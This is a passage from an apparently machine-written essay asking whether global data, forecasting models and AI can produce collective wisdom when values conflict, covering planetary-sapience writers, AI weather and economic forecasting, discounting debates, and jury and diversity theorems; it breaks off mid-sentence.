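# Can global data and machine intelligence produce collective wisdom when values conflict?

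## What is being claimed, and what would count as collective wisdom?

Collective wisdom is a group's ability to choose well among both ends and the means to them. It takes more than accurate shared beliefs. A group can know exactly what its economy does to its rivers and still choose badly, because its members want different things or because the things they all want conflict. Over the past century, some writers have hoped that worldwide communication, and more recently satellites, sensors and artificial intelligence, would give humanity a common intelligence able to choose between possible futures. The natural opponents of this hope are value pluralists, who hold that there are several ultimate values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. Many of them conclude that no amount of data will settle how to rank those values.

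### From the noosphere to planetary sapience

The hope for collective wisdom on a global scale predates machine intelligence. In *World Brain* (1938), H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, which specialists would keep up to date and which he expected to give people everywhere a common picture of reality. According to Nathan Gardels in *AI Is The Key To Planetary Self-Awareness*, the palaeontologist and theologian Pierre Teilhard de Chardin foresaw communication networks that would connect everyone into a "noosphere", a layer of shared reason around the Earth, comparable to the atmosphere. Teilhard thought the noosphere would end in a God-like "omega point", while the scientist Vladimir Vernadsky used the same word for a purely material stage of evolution. Vidal, who has tried to restate the concept in terms of modern systems theory, cites the complaint that Vernadsky's version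 leaves unclear exactly what the noosphere is and what would bring it about.

In *Planetary Sapience*, Benjamin Bratton answers that complaint by starting from equipment that already exists. Satellites, cables and data centres form what he calls planetary-scale computation, a "smart exoskeleton" that the Earth has only recently evolved. Its great achievement so far is knowledge. No single observer could have established that the whole planet is warming. That took a worldwide network of sensors and simulations on supercomputers, so Bratton counts the idea of climate change as a product of planetary computation. He borrows the term "epistemological technology" from the novelist Stanisław Lem for a technology that matters mostly for what it reveals. The microscope is an example, because it revealed microbes and so permanently changed how people who knew about them saw surfaces.

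Humans have altered ecosystems for centuries, largely by accident. Now that they can see the result, Bratton argues, they can and must reshape the planet on purpose, a project he calls terraforming. His means include geoengineering, automation and biotechnology. The aim is the "composition and enforcement" of a common future that is "more rich, diverse and viable".

"Rich", "diverse" and "viable" are three standards, though, and a future could do better on one and worse on another. "Enforcement" also requires an enforcer. Bratton is aware of at least part of the difficulty, since he writes that the project's vision lies in what people use the computing for, not in the infrastructure. On his account, then, the machinery shows people their situation, and the purposes have to come from somewhere else.

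It is hard to pin down whether "sapience" includes choosing purposes, because writers use the term in stronger and weaker senses. Gardels uses it to mean simply wisdom. Rimma Boshernitsan, in *Our Emerging Planetary Nervous System*, defines planetary sapience as the Earth's capacity, through its technical and cultural systems, to know something about itself and act accordingly, but she also expects "a new kind of wisdom" once people align computation with human judgment and natural limits. According to Gardels in *The Infrastructure Of Planetary Sapience*, Nils Gilman of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, uses the term for a possible future in which mature technology restores and maintains a balance with the biosphere.

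Gilman is cautious about what would follow. In a Long Now interview about *Children of a Modest Star* (2024), the book he wrote with Jonathan Blake, Blake describes planetary sapience as "technologically enabled", meaning that people know about planetary processes only through sensing and computation. Gilman adds that every scientific finding is provisional and that he expects no structure of government to settle every issue permanently. Gardels claims much more when he writes that planetary-scale computation "is disclosing the imperative of forging a common future". Sensors can detect carbon dioxide accumulating in the air, but they cannot supply the further premise an imperative needs about what is worth protecting and what should be given up to protect it.

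### One circle, two positions

In a later talk, *After Alignment*, Bratton applied the idea to AI. Antikythera, the research programme on the philosophy of computation that he directs at the Berggruen Institute, published the talk. Alignment usually means the effort to make AI systems pursue human aims and values. Bratton accepts it as a tactic for getting a machine to do what its operators intend, but finds it inadequate as a foundation for the long-term course of AI. He would steer machine intelligence toward planetary sapience "in the service of viable long term futures" instead of aligning it strongly with human values.

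Bratton's reason is that AI may be most valuable for revealing what human culture has not yet grasped. An astronomical instrument that only confirmed what its users already believed would have taught them nothing. He therefore thinks alignment should run in both directions, with AI absorbing the wisdom of culture and culture adapting to what AI reveals. Where keeping the planet viable conflicts with inherited traditions, he does not want to put the traditions first.

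The Copernican comparison works well for facts, since people gave up their belief about the Earth's position because it was false. It is much less clear how a discovery could similarly show that a culture is wrong about how much present hardship a stable climate is worth. Viability is also a weak guide to choice, because it rules out futures in which societies or ecosystems collapse but leaves open which of the remaining futures to prefer, and most political argument is about those.

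Gardels, who edits the magazine *Noema* and co-founded the Berggruen Institute, makes the opposing case in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*. He argues that no single conception of the good life suits all times, places and peoples, and that human nature "stubbornly resists the rationalization of the many into the one". He contrasts an early OpenAI statement that AI should extend individual human wills in the spirit of liberty with a Chinese regulator's demand that generated content embody "core socialist values". Western values are not uniform either. Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral told the *New York Times* that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways. Gardels concludes that aligning AI with universal values must above all mean recognising particular ones.

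This evidence is thin. Gardels concedes that his contrast between an individualist West and a communal China risks essentialism, and statements by companies and regulators are a poor guide to what the people of a country care about. Still, the essay raises a question about his own position, because he has written both that technology reveals the need for one common future and that humanity's values will not fit one model.

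The two positions could both be true, since people could share a planet, and some rules for keeping it habitable, without sharing a conception of the good life. But somebody would have to decide which rules, and who would bear the burden. Gardels admits in *The Third Great Decentering* that the new planetary awareness is so far as much an area of dispute as of common ground. The circle has not resolved this problem. The announcement of the Berggruen Institute's *Noema VII* (2026) describes a humanity with "no shared ideational framework" and, in the next sentence, suggests that the time has come for a "synchronous global rethink."

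### Data, knowledge, prediction and wisdom

One problem is that the hopeful writers conflate data, knowledge, prediction and wisdom. Data are records, such as a temperature reading, a satellite image or a hospital's address. Knowledge is what people can justifiably conclude from records and theory together, for instance that a storm passed over the hospital. Predictions are about what has not yet happened, including what would happen if people acted one way rather than another. Wisdom involves, at least, judging which of the predicted outcomes to bring about.

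Machine analysis of global data usually stops at forecasting, and Google's Earth AI, a family of models for geographical data, is an example. Gardels reproduces a ranking, by difficulty, of the questions it is meant to answer. The easiest involve retrieving a fact, such as the highest temperature in New York in August 2020. Harder ones involve relating one source to another, such as finding how many Louisiana hospitals were in areas of severe storm when Hurricane Katrina came ashore. The hardest involve forecasting, such as predicting which Indian cities will have the most vulnerable populations at high risk of flooding by a given date. Whether a government should then spend its money on flood walls in those cities or on schools elsewhere is a different kind of question, because even a perfect forecast of what each would achieve would not settle it.

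Failing to act on knowledge is a different problem. Boshernitsan describes the Canadian wildfires of 2023, when satellites had tracked the hotspots and experts had issued warnings, but nobody turned the information into timely action. Everyone involved wanted the towns to survive. Her success story is Whale Safe, a system that helps ships off California slow down when whales are near. Here too the goals were compatible by her account, since participating fleets cut the risk of fatal collisions without interrupting commerce. Better coordination is worth having in such cases, but they provide little evidence about cases in which protecting one thing means giving up another.

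For those, a definition of wisdom has to allow that there may be no calculation to perform. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, offer one. The eleven authors are psychologists and computer scientists, and their preprint had not passed peer review. They define wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, meaning problems that analytic techniques cannot settle. A problem may be intractable because:

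- conflicting values are at stake that nobody can put on the same scale;
- the decision will change the preferences of the person who makes it;
- nobody can list the possible outcomes or assign probabilities to them without being arbitrary;
- the process is chaotic, or keeps changing;
- the case lies far outside anyone's experience or data;
- the best answer would take an infeasible amount of computing to find.

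More records and faster machines would help with the last two, and perhaps somewhat with chaos and change. They would not help with the first, if such values exist, because even a complete description of the world would not give those values a common scale.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish two layers of strategy. The first deals with the problem itself, often through rules of thumb. In their example, Willa's children are quarrelling over money, and she persuades them to compromise for the sake of their relationship as siblings. She may have relied on a rule such as "prioritize family relationships". This rule settles the matter only because it already ranks kinship above money, and someone with another rule would have settled it differently. The second layer, which they call metacognitive, regulates the first. It includes admitting the limits of one's knowledge, seeking other perspectives,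 balancing interests, and noticing when a familiar rule does not suit the case. Willa, for example, would question her advice if one child were taking advantage of the other.

So the definition describes how a wise person deliberates, and two people who deliberate equally well could still reach different conclusions. An older psychological account, Robert Sternberg's 1998 balance theory, requires more. As Johnson and colleagues summarise it, wise people use their knowledge and skill to achieve the common good. Guided by positive ethical values, they balance their own interests against those of others and of society, and the short term against the long. That sounds closer to what the planetary writers want, but it assumes that people can identify the common good, which is what the parties to a dispute about the planet's future disagree about.

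Neither account was designed for groups, but both can be extended to them. A group would show collective wisdom if it learned what its options would lead to, took the affected interests and values into account, recognized which conflicts its usual methods could not settle, and decided in a way it could explain and later revise. A society could have a very accurate forecasting system and still fail to meet this standard.

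### Pluralism, relativism and disagreement

Everybody accepts that people value many things, but philosophers disagree about how many of those values are ultimate. Elinor Mason describes the two sides in *Value Pluralism* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Monists hold that there is only one ultimate value. A monist who thinks this value is well-being can agree that friendship, forests and freedom matter, but will say they matter because they contribute to well-being. Pluralists hold that there are several ultimate values, which can't be reduced to one another or to a "supervalue" above them.

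How much one can expect from data depends on whether there is one ultimate value or several. If well-being is the only ultimate value, and people can measure it, then choosing between futures is a matter of predicting well-being and adding it up, and a planetary computer would be the right tool. The strongest version of the hopeful claim therefore needs monism, or another view that allows values to be added up. Pluralism rules out the argument from a single value but leaves others open. Pluralists disagree about whether plural values must lack a common measure, and about what people could settle by reasoning if they did.

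One argument for pluralism, made by Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams among others, is that a person can choose correctly and still reasonably regret what she gave up. Her regret would be odd if she had only chosen more of something over less of it, but it makes sense if the rejected option offered something different in kind. Monism is simpler, and its defenders have done much of their work once they have named the supreme value. Pluralists still have to explain how anyone compares values that have nothing more basic in common.

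Pluralism differs from relativism, though readers often confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines relativism as the view that moral truth or justification is relative to a culture or society. A relativist may say that letting a forest die is wrong in one society and permissible in another. A pluralist can say that poverty and the loss of the forest are both bad everywhere, and that sometimes people can prevent only one of them. A pluralist also doesn't have to accept every value that somebody professes. Weinstock (1998) points out in *Moral pluralism* that pluralism, unlike relativism, places rational constraints on what can count as a moral value.

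Value disagreement, which differs from both, means that people hold different values or rank them differently. It can exist whether or not pluralism is true. For example, two monists can disagree about whether the one ultimate value is pleasure or the satisfaction of desires. Values can also conflict without any disagreement between people. One person may be torn between caring for a parent and pursuing a vocation abroad, and all the members of a community may feel the same pull in both directions. The examples in Gardels's essay on Babel are all disagreements between societies, which are compatible with pluralism but do not establish it.

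The distinction matters because most tools for collective choice address disagreement between people. Voting, bargaining and averaging turn differing preferences into a decision that people may accept. But everyone may agree that two values are at stake while nobody can say which should give way. A vote then has no disagreement to resolve, and averaging people's identical uncertainties leaves them just as uncertain. Even when a vote does produce a winner, it shows which option more people wanted, and the loss of the other value is just as great. The tools are still useful, since societies have to stop arguing at some point and act. But finding agreement does not by itself show that a method has dealt with the conflict of values.

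### Three plans

Suppose humanity could adopt one of three climate plans. Plan A cuts emissions fast and slows income growth in poor countries. Plan B lets economies grow fast and spends part of the proceeds on adapting to more warming. Plan C also lets economies grow fast, and cools the planet by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere. Three values are at stake: relief of poverty, intact ecosystems, and freedom from dependence on a global managing authority. How the plans rank on each value is assumed for the sake of argument, not forecast.

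| | Relief of poverty | Intact ecosystems | Freedom from a global authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | worst | best | middle |
| Plan B | middle | worst | best |
| Plan C | best | middle | worst |

Plan C ranks last on freedom because someone would have to maintain the cooling, and decide how much there should be, for as long as the greenhouse gases stayed in the air. Plan A also poses a problem for freedom. Gardels reports that Blake and Gilman have proposed a "Planetary Atmospheric Steward" with power to set binding limits on emissions. The social critic Ivan Illich had warned against a managed global ecology as early as 1989.

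Better data and models could correct every entry in this table. They might show that fast cuts in emissions hardly slow growth, which would make Plan A much more attractive and remove part of the conflict. But if the entries are correct, each plan is best on one value and worst on another, and the table does not show which column should count for more. A monist would convert all three columns into one. If people each cared about only one column, they would have a disagreement, which they could try to settle by bargaining or voting. People who all cared about all three columns would still face a conflict of values, even if they agreed with one another about everything.

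The main question therefore divides into several: whether data and AI can predict the results of each plan, when pooled judgments are better than a single good one, whether data can reveal what people value, whether a fair rule can combine their rankings, how to choose when values have no common measure, and what discussion can settle that voting cannot. Three further questions are whether humanity must choose a single plan at all, what an AI adviser on that choice should be built to do, and who has the right to use one.

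## Can global data and AI tell us what each choice would lead to?

The hopeful writers have a stronger case on this question than on any other. In several fields, machines now predict better than the people and institutions that used to be best at it. The evidence is strongest for the weather and good for political and economic events a few months away. It is weakest for predicting what would happen over decades if people did one thing instead of another, which is what choosing between Plans A, B and C requires.

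### Predicting the Earth

Conventional weather forecasters estimate the present state of the atmosphere, then use a supercomputer to calculate the next state from the equations of physics. An Earth-system foundation model instead learns from data how to predict the next state. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's version, Aurora, which was trained on over a million hours of reconstructed past weather, old forecasts and climate simulations.

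Aurora has three parts. An encoder converts data of different kinds and resolutions into a common three-dimensional form. A processor takes the state of the atmosphere at two successive moments and computes the state six hours later. A decoder turns the result back into temperatures, winds and other variables. For longer forecasts, Aurora uses its own prediction as the new input, so a ten-day weather forecast takes forty steps. Training adjusted the model's 1.3 billion parameters to shrink the average gap between predicted and recorded states. A shorter second round of training then adapted the model to each task, such as forecasting air pollution or ocean waves.

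Aurora matched or beat the European air-quality system on 74% of the quantities that Bodnar and colleagues compared, and ran about 50,000 times faster. For waves, the figure was 86%. In high-resolution ten-day weather forecasts, Aurora had the smaller error on 92% of the quantities. It also predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones up to five days ahead better than seven official forecasting centres. Four days before Typhoon Doksuri struck in 2023, Aurora correctly predicted that it would reach the Philippines, while the official forecasts placed it off Taiwan.

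Aurora still needs conventional systems to supply its starting conditions, and much of its training data came from decades of work on physical models. Ten days is also a very short time for a climate plan. For longer periods, governments rely mostly on physical simulation. The European Union's Destination Earth programme, which began operating in 2024, is the most ambitious public attempt to make such simulation usable. It builds "digital twins" of the Earth, which are detailed simulations, tied to observations, that users can query. One covers extreme weather over the next few days. Another projects the climate decades ahead in cells about five kilometres wide, and planners can use it to simulate how a past storm would have unfolded in a warmer world.

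None of this covers people, but Google's Earth AI does. Bell, Aides and colleagues (2025), in *Earth AI*, combine models of satellite imagery and weather with a model of population, which condenses maps, search trends and data on how busy places are into a numerical summary of each district. Combining sources somewhat improved predictions of official disaster-risk scores for American neighbourhoods. Imagery or population data alone accounted for 54% of the variation in scores on average, and the two together for 60%. For river flooding, the two together accounted for only 29%.

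People can put questions to these models in ordinary language through an AI agent, a language model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such agent scored 63 out of 100 on open-ended problems from practitioners, while the same language model with only web search, maps and code scored 3. Google was testing its own product, however, and the score measures how fully an answer met the requirements of a workflow that three experts had agreed on. A sound workflow can still produce a wrong prediction, and the test did not check whether any predictions came true.

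### Predicting people

Until recently, the best forecasters of human affairs were superforecasters, people with consistently outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) placed its professional forecasters ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. By July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of real events. The leading system combines the forecasts of several models.

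On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning system's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

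Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the July comparison compares improving machines with a single round of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute concedes that its own comparison becomes less reliable over time. The cup partly answers the objection because humans competed in it live, but they were not necessarily the world's best, and its forecasts reach only four months ahead.

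A government choosing a policy also needs a forecast of what the policy would cause. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the most direct test so far. Vivalt gave language models the advance plans of economic studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to predict results they could not yet have seen. She measured errors in standard deviations, which reflect how much people ordinarily differ on an outcome. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect found in the other papers. Most of the models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also roughly accurate, since about 80% of the results fell inside the ranges to which they had given an 80% chance.

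So machines can predict some effects of some interventions quite well, but nobody can run a randomised trial on a planet's energy system. The trials they predicted were well documented, and most had small effects. Of the 14,103 questions that Vivalt's method first produced, 1,459 remained after matching with published results and later screening.

Without a trial, we can easily confuse what accompanies a choice with what it causes. If countries that cut emissions fast have less poverty, for example, they may have cut fast because they were already rich. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still rated them below top superforecasters on these.

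These forecasts are hard to check because if a government adopts Plan A, nobody can observe what Plan B would have done. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, get round this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game about rival civilisations. They copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play both versions on. These causal tests are still pilots, but in the ordinary forecasts, the models' average error on numerical questions was almost five times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. In a companion analysis they cite, which looked at forecasts of a civilisation's treasury, about half of the outcomes at the longest ranges fell below a level that the model had given only a one-in-ten chance of falling below. A planner who trusted those forecasts would have badly underestimated the risk of running short of money. The numbers don't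 transfer to the real world, because Freeciv is far simpler and its computer players follow fixed rules, but a climate plan would also depend on long-range forecasts.

### What prediction misses

Some choices have no precedent. Nobody has ever cooled the planet on purpose for decades, as Plan C would. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put reflective particles in the stratosphere and cooled the Earth for a year or two. Scientists can learn something about the physics from it, but not whether rival governments would keep such a scheme running for a century, or what would follow if they stopped. More records of the past would improve forecasts of the physics much more than forecasts of the politics.

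A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, because people react to it. If a government announces that a district will flood, families may move away and the predicted deaths never occur. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Forecasters can try to allow for the reaction, and in 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that, under certain conditions, a public forecast that does so can still come true. But there may be more than one such forecast. "The bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" might each come true if depositors believed it, so a forecaster who picks one is choosing the outcome. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, traders already use forecasts from the startup Mantic, which has also worked for the British government.

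The data are also thinner in some places than others. Bell and colleagues tested their population model in 17 countries by hiding some districts and predicting four measurements there, including population density and night-time light. The model accounted for 92% of the variation in the United States and 63% in Nigeria, the only African country in the test. Poverty alone can't explain the gap, since India scored 90%. The gap probably arises because the model depends partly on traces people leave online, but Bell and colleagues did not test this. In global decisions, the people whose poverty Plan A might prolong may therefore be those for whom the models are least accurate.

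Richardson and Munster (2023), in *Pluralising the Planetary*, think gaps like this are permanent. They use the historian Paul Edwards's term "data friction" for the resistance that data meet between instruments and models, and argue that any machine image of the planet will stay "radically incomplete". Aurora is evidence that engineers can overcome much of this friction for the atmosphere. Incompleteness alone is also a weak objection, because a forecast only has to be good enough for the decision at hand. It becomes a serious objection when the missing information would change the decision.

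### Hayek's argument and the machines

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to expect that. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central planning, which Otto Neurath had wanted to carry out without a common unit of value. Hayek claimed that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. No statistician could collect this knowledge for a planner in time, since statistics are useful because they leave out such details. Prices convey some of it instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without having to know why.

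Two further points make the argument harder to answer. Much skill is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit, meaning that people have it but can't state it. And in a 1968 lecture, Hayek called competition a discovery procedure, in which firms find out by trying what customers will pay for and how much it costs to make, so a planner has no record to collect before they try.

The modern reply to Hayek is that sensors and AI capture much of the knowledge he thought would stay scattered. Satellites can show which fields are dry, and a company can track every ship. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, describes an AI agent that worked through Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. The forecaster now thinks tacit judgment matters less than he once believed, because people often use it in place of analysis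 they have no time to do.

This reply answers part of Hayek's argument. The Ethiopian results were obscure, but somebody had written them down. A farmer may know that her neighbours will share a pump but not a well. Even if no document records this, an interviewer could ask her. But she may not know what she would do if Plan A doubled the price of diesel until it happens, so asking her may not reveal it.

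Prediction markets, where people bet on events, allow a rough test of AI forecasting. Their prices pool what many bettors know, and ForecastBench gives the current price to the forecasters it scores on market questions. Dominus (2026) calculates that by August 2026, 442 of these forecasters had done worse than the price they were given, and none had beaten it once he allowed for the number of comparisons. Some AI traders do report large profits, including one developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million, but a few big winners don't show how AI traders typically do. So far AI seems to add to the knowledge in market prices more than it replaces them, so a planner who abolished the markets would deprive AI forecasters of one of their best sources of information.

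### The same forecast, opposite advice

Suppose all these problems were solved, and a model correctly predicted that emissions today would cause $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. To work out how much people should spend now to prevent it, economists use discounting, which converts a future sum into its equivalent today. They divide the sum by (1 + r) once for every year of waiting, where r is the discount rate. At 1% a year, the $1 trillion is equivalent to about $370 billion today, and at 5% to about $7.6 billion. A measure that costs $50 billion and prevents all the damage would therefore be well worth the money at 1% but not at 5%, even though the forecast is the same.

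Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed mainly about this. Stern, who reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government in 2006, called for strong action at once, while Nordhaus favoured a slower start. Both used a standard formula, r = δ + ηg, where g is the growth of consumption per person, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is the rate at which well-being itself counts for less merely because it comes later.

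| | δ | η | g | r | $1 trillion in 100 years, today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | about $4.7 billion |

Growth is an empirical question that better data could in principle settle, but most of the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates came from δ and η. If they had agreed on growth, the gap would have shrunk by only a sixth to a third, depending on whose growth figure they used.

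Stern held that the only good reason to count later people's well-being for less is that they might never exist, and his 0.1% represents the yearly risk of human extinction. This is an ethical position that no measurement of the economy could refute. Nordhaus chose his values to fit the returns that investors earn. His case has some force, because money that earns 5.5% elsewhere might leave future people better off than the same money spent on cutting emissions. Whether such returns will last for a century and whether anyone would pass the proceeds on to the people harmed by warming are empirical questions. But people not yet born make no investments, so inferring what a society owes them from how investors behave requires an ethical judgment.

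The ethical reasons for choosing a value of η also conflict. With η at 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, and with η at 2 it is worth four times as much. The higher value gives more weight to the poor, but it is also a reason to spend less on future people if they will be richer than people today.

Less famous choices have similar effects. Vivalt points out that ranking interventions by their effects in standard deviations treats every outcome as equally valuable, so a gain of one standard deviation in school attendance counts as much as the same gain in health. Someone also has to decide how much risk to accept. If a decision-maker picked the top tenth of her cases by their best plausible result instead of their expected result, between 21% and 40% of her picks would change.

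### What is left of the three plans

Better prediction could rule out a plan. Plan C already ranks last on freedom from a global authority. If models showed that its cooling would disrupt the monsoon so badly that the plan also ranked last on poverty and ecosystems, people could reject it without first agreeing how much each value matters. Prediction could also end disputes about facts, such as when people oppose Plan A only because they expect it to slow growth. Some political disputes that look like conflicts of values may well be about facts, and it would be useful to find out which.

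Even if the ranking of the three plans survives such checks, the values still conflict. Filling in just the "relief of poverty" column of the table also requires a value judgment. Plan A slows the incomes of poor people living now, while Plan B exposes their grandchildren to more warming. Whoever ranks the plans must first decide how much one generation's poverty counts against another's.

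## When do many pooled judgments beat one good judgment?

Perhaps a large number of people can settle how much one generation's poverty counts against another's, even if no forecast can. A crowd sometimes judges much better than its members do, and mathematicians have worked out fairly exactly when. The members have to be right more often than wrong, and they have to make different mistakes. The question also has to have a right answer, and questions of value may not have one.

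### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to be right when a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly (competence), and that whether one voter is right doesn't affect how likely the others are to be right (independence). Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

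Suppose three voters are each right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if all three are (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which adds up to about 65%. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table.

| Each voter's probability of being right | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Whether a crowd beats a single judge depends on how good the judge is. A judge who is right 70% of the time does better than a group of three voters in the top row but worse than a group of eleven. It takes about 40 such voters to match an expert who is right 90% of the time. In the bottom row, each voter is right slightly less often than a coin flip would be, but a crowd of 101 is almost certain to be wrong.

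Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, give a reason not to expect voters like those in the bottom row. Anyone who discovered that she was usually wrong could become usually right by reversing her judgments. But she can discover this only if she eventually learns the right answers.

A more serious problem is that competence and independence rarely hold together. Suppose an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in the security footage. Most jurors who see the footage will vote to convict, even if they never speak to one another, and a thousand jurors will make the same mistake as twelve. Across all trials, jurors may well be competent, but their errors aren't independent, because the same evidence can mislead many of them at once. If we look only at trials with this footage, the remaining differences between jurors are mostly private, such as how attentive they are. Their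 errors are then plausibly independent, but the jurors are no longer competent, because each is probably wrong.

Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore weaken the competence condition, assuming only that voters face helpful circumstances at least as often as equally misleading ones. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy no longer approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the limit on their accuracy depends on the evidence the voters share. If that evidence misleads people in one case out of ten and helps them in the other nine, a majority vote among a million people will be wrong about one time in ten.

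Voters who copy one another can do as much damage. In one model that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each voter forms a judgment but may then follow an opinion leader instead. If everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time and voters follow the leader more than one time in six, even a very large electorate is right only 60% of the time, because the majority is right exactly when the leader is.

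### Averaging guesses

People who estimate a quantity can average their guesses instead of voting. The "diversity prediction theorem", which the social scientist Scott Page has made popular, is an identity that holds for any set of guesses:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

The crowd's error is the difference between the average guess and the truth, and the variance is the average squared difference between each guess and the average guess. The average of the individuals' squared errors equals the crowd's squared error plus the variance. This holds because each person's error is the difference between her guess and the average guess, plus the crowd's error. When we square these sums and average them over everyone, the cross terms cancel, since the differences from the average guess add up to zero.

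For example, suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 6, 10 and 17. Their squared errors are 16, 0 and 49, which average 21.67. The average guess is 11, so the variance of the guesses is (25 + 1 + 36) / 3 = 20.67. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error leaves 1, which matches the squared error of the average guess, (11 − 10)² = 1.

The crowd did much better than its typical member but worse than the person who guessed 10. If we had known in advance that she was the best judge, we should have asked only her. Averaging is useful mainly when nobody knows who the best judge is, or when even the best judge makes large errors.

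More disagreement doesn't necessarily make a crowd more accurate, even though the variance has a minus sign in front of it. If the third person guesses 27 instead of 17, the variance quadruples, but the crowd's squared error still rises from 1 to nearly 19, because her guess adds more to the average individual error than to the variance. Disagreement helps when it comes from errors on opposite sides of the truth, which cancel out.

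### Does diversity beat ability?

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a team picked at random from a pool of capable people can outperform a team of the best individuals when each team works on a problem together.

Their main evidence was a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues later repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100, where higher points stand for better answers. Each problem solver is a short program defined by three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the numbers 12, 4 and 5 checks the point 12 places ahead and moves there if it is higher. It then does the same with 4 and 5, and repeats the cycle until none of the three leads higher. In a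 group, the next solver starts where the last one got stuck.

Nine randomly chosen solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best, and the random group did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best solvers lost because they were too alike. In one run, all nine of them used the numbers 4 and 12, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result to defend democracy. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) quotes her argument that nobody can pick the right experts in advance, because nobody can predict which problems a society will face. Including everyone as equals, she argues, brings in the widest range of ways of thinking. She therefore expects open discussion followed by a majority vote to produce better solutions than rule by a few, and she suggests replacing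 elected representatives with randomly selected citizens.

Hong and Page had added a theorem to explain their simulation. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem fails if two answers can be equally good. She argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. It assumes that the best solver sometimes gets stuck, that some other solver can always improve on any answer short of the best, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. Her example has six solvers and unlimited copies of each. Fifty solvers drawn at random will almost certainly include all six, which together always find the best answer. The best fifty out of 10,000 will all be copies of the single best solver, which sometimes gets stuck. So the theorem compares all the solvers with just one of them, and it has no bearing on whom to hire or who should govern.

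Thompson reproduced the simulation but attributed its result to randomness. Groups she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random group. Defenders have replied to some of her points. According to Grim and colleagues, Page showed that the problem with ties is easy to fix, and other diverse groups regularly beat random ones. These replies defend the simulation better than the theorem, but Hong and Page's claim always rested mainly on the simulation.

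Another objection, from Grim and colleagues, weakens the political argument more. When every height is random, a solver does well on one problem only by luck, so its success doesn't carry over to the next. A real expert on fuel efficiency should be able to judge both this year's cars and next year's. When Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights and skill did carry over, groups of experts usually won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and draws a harsher conclusion, that the original models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. Landemore's argument therefore depends on how far political skill carries over from one problem to the next, which the simulations cannot establish.

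Romaniega lists another assumption, which is more important when values conflict: all the solvers agree about which of two options is better. Suppose one person judges the three climate plans by how much they relieve poverty and another by how well they keep ecosystems intact. The first moves the group from Plan A to Plan C, and the second moves it back. Their different ways of thinking don't help them find the best plan, because they disagree about which plan is better.

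### What shared error does

It's possible to calculate how much a crowd loses when its members make similar mistakes. Suppose n estimates are equally reliable, and their errors have an average correlation of r, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

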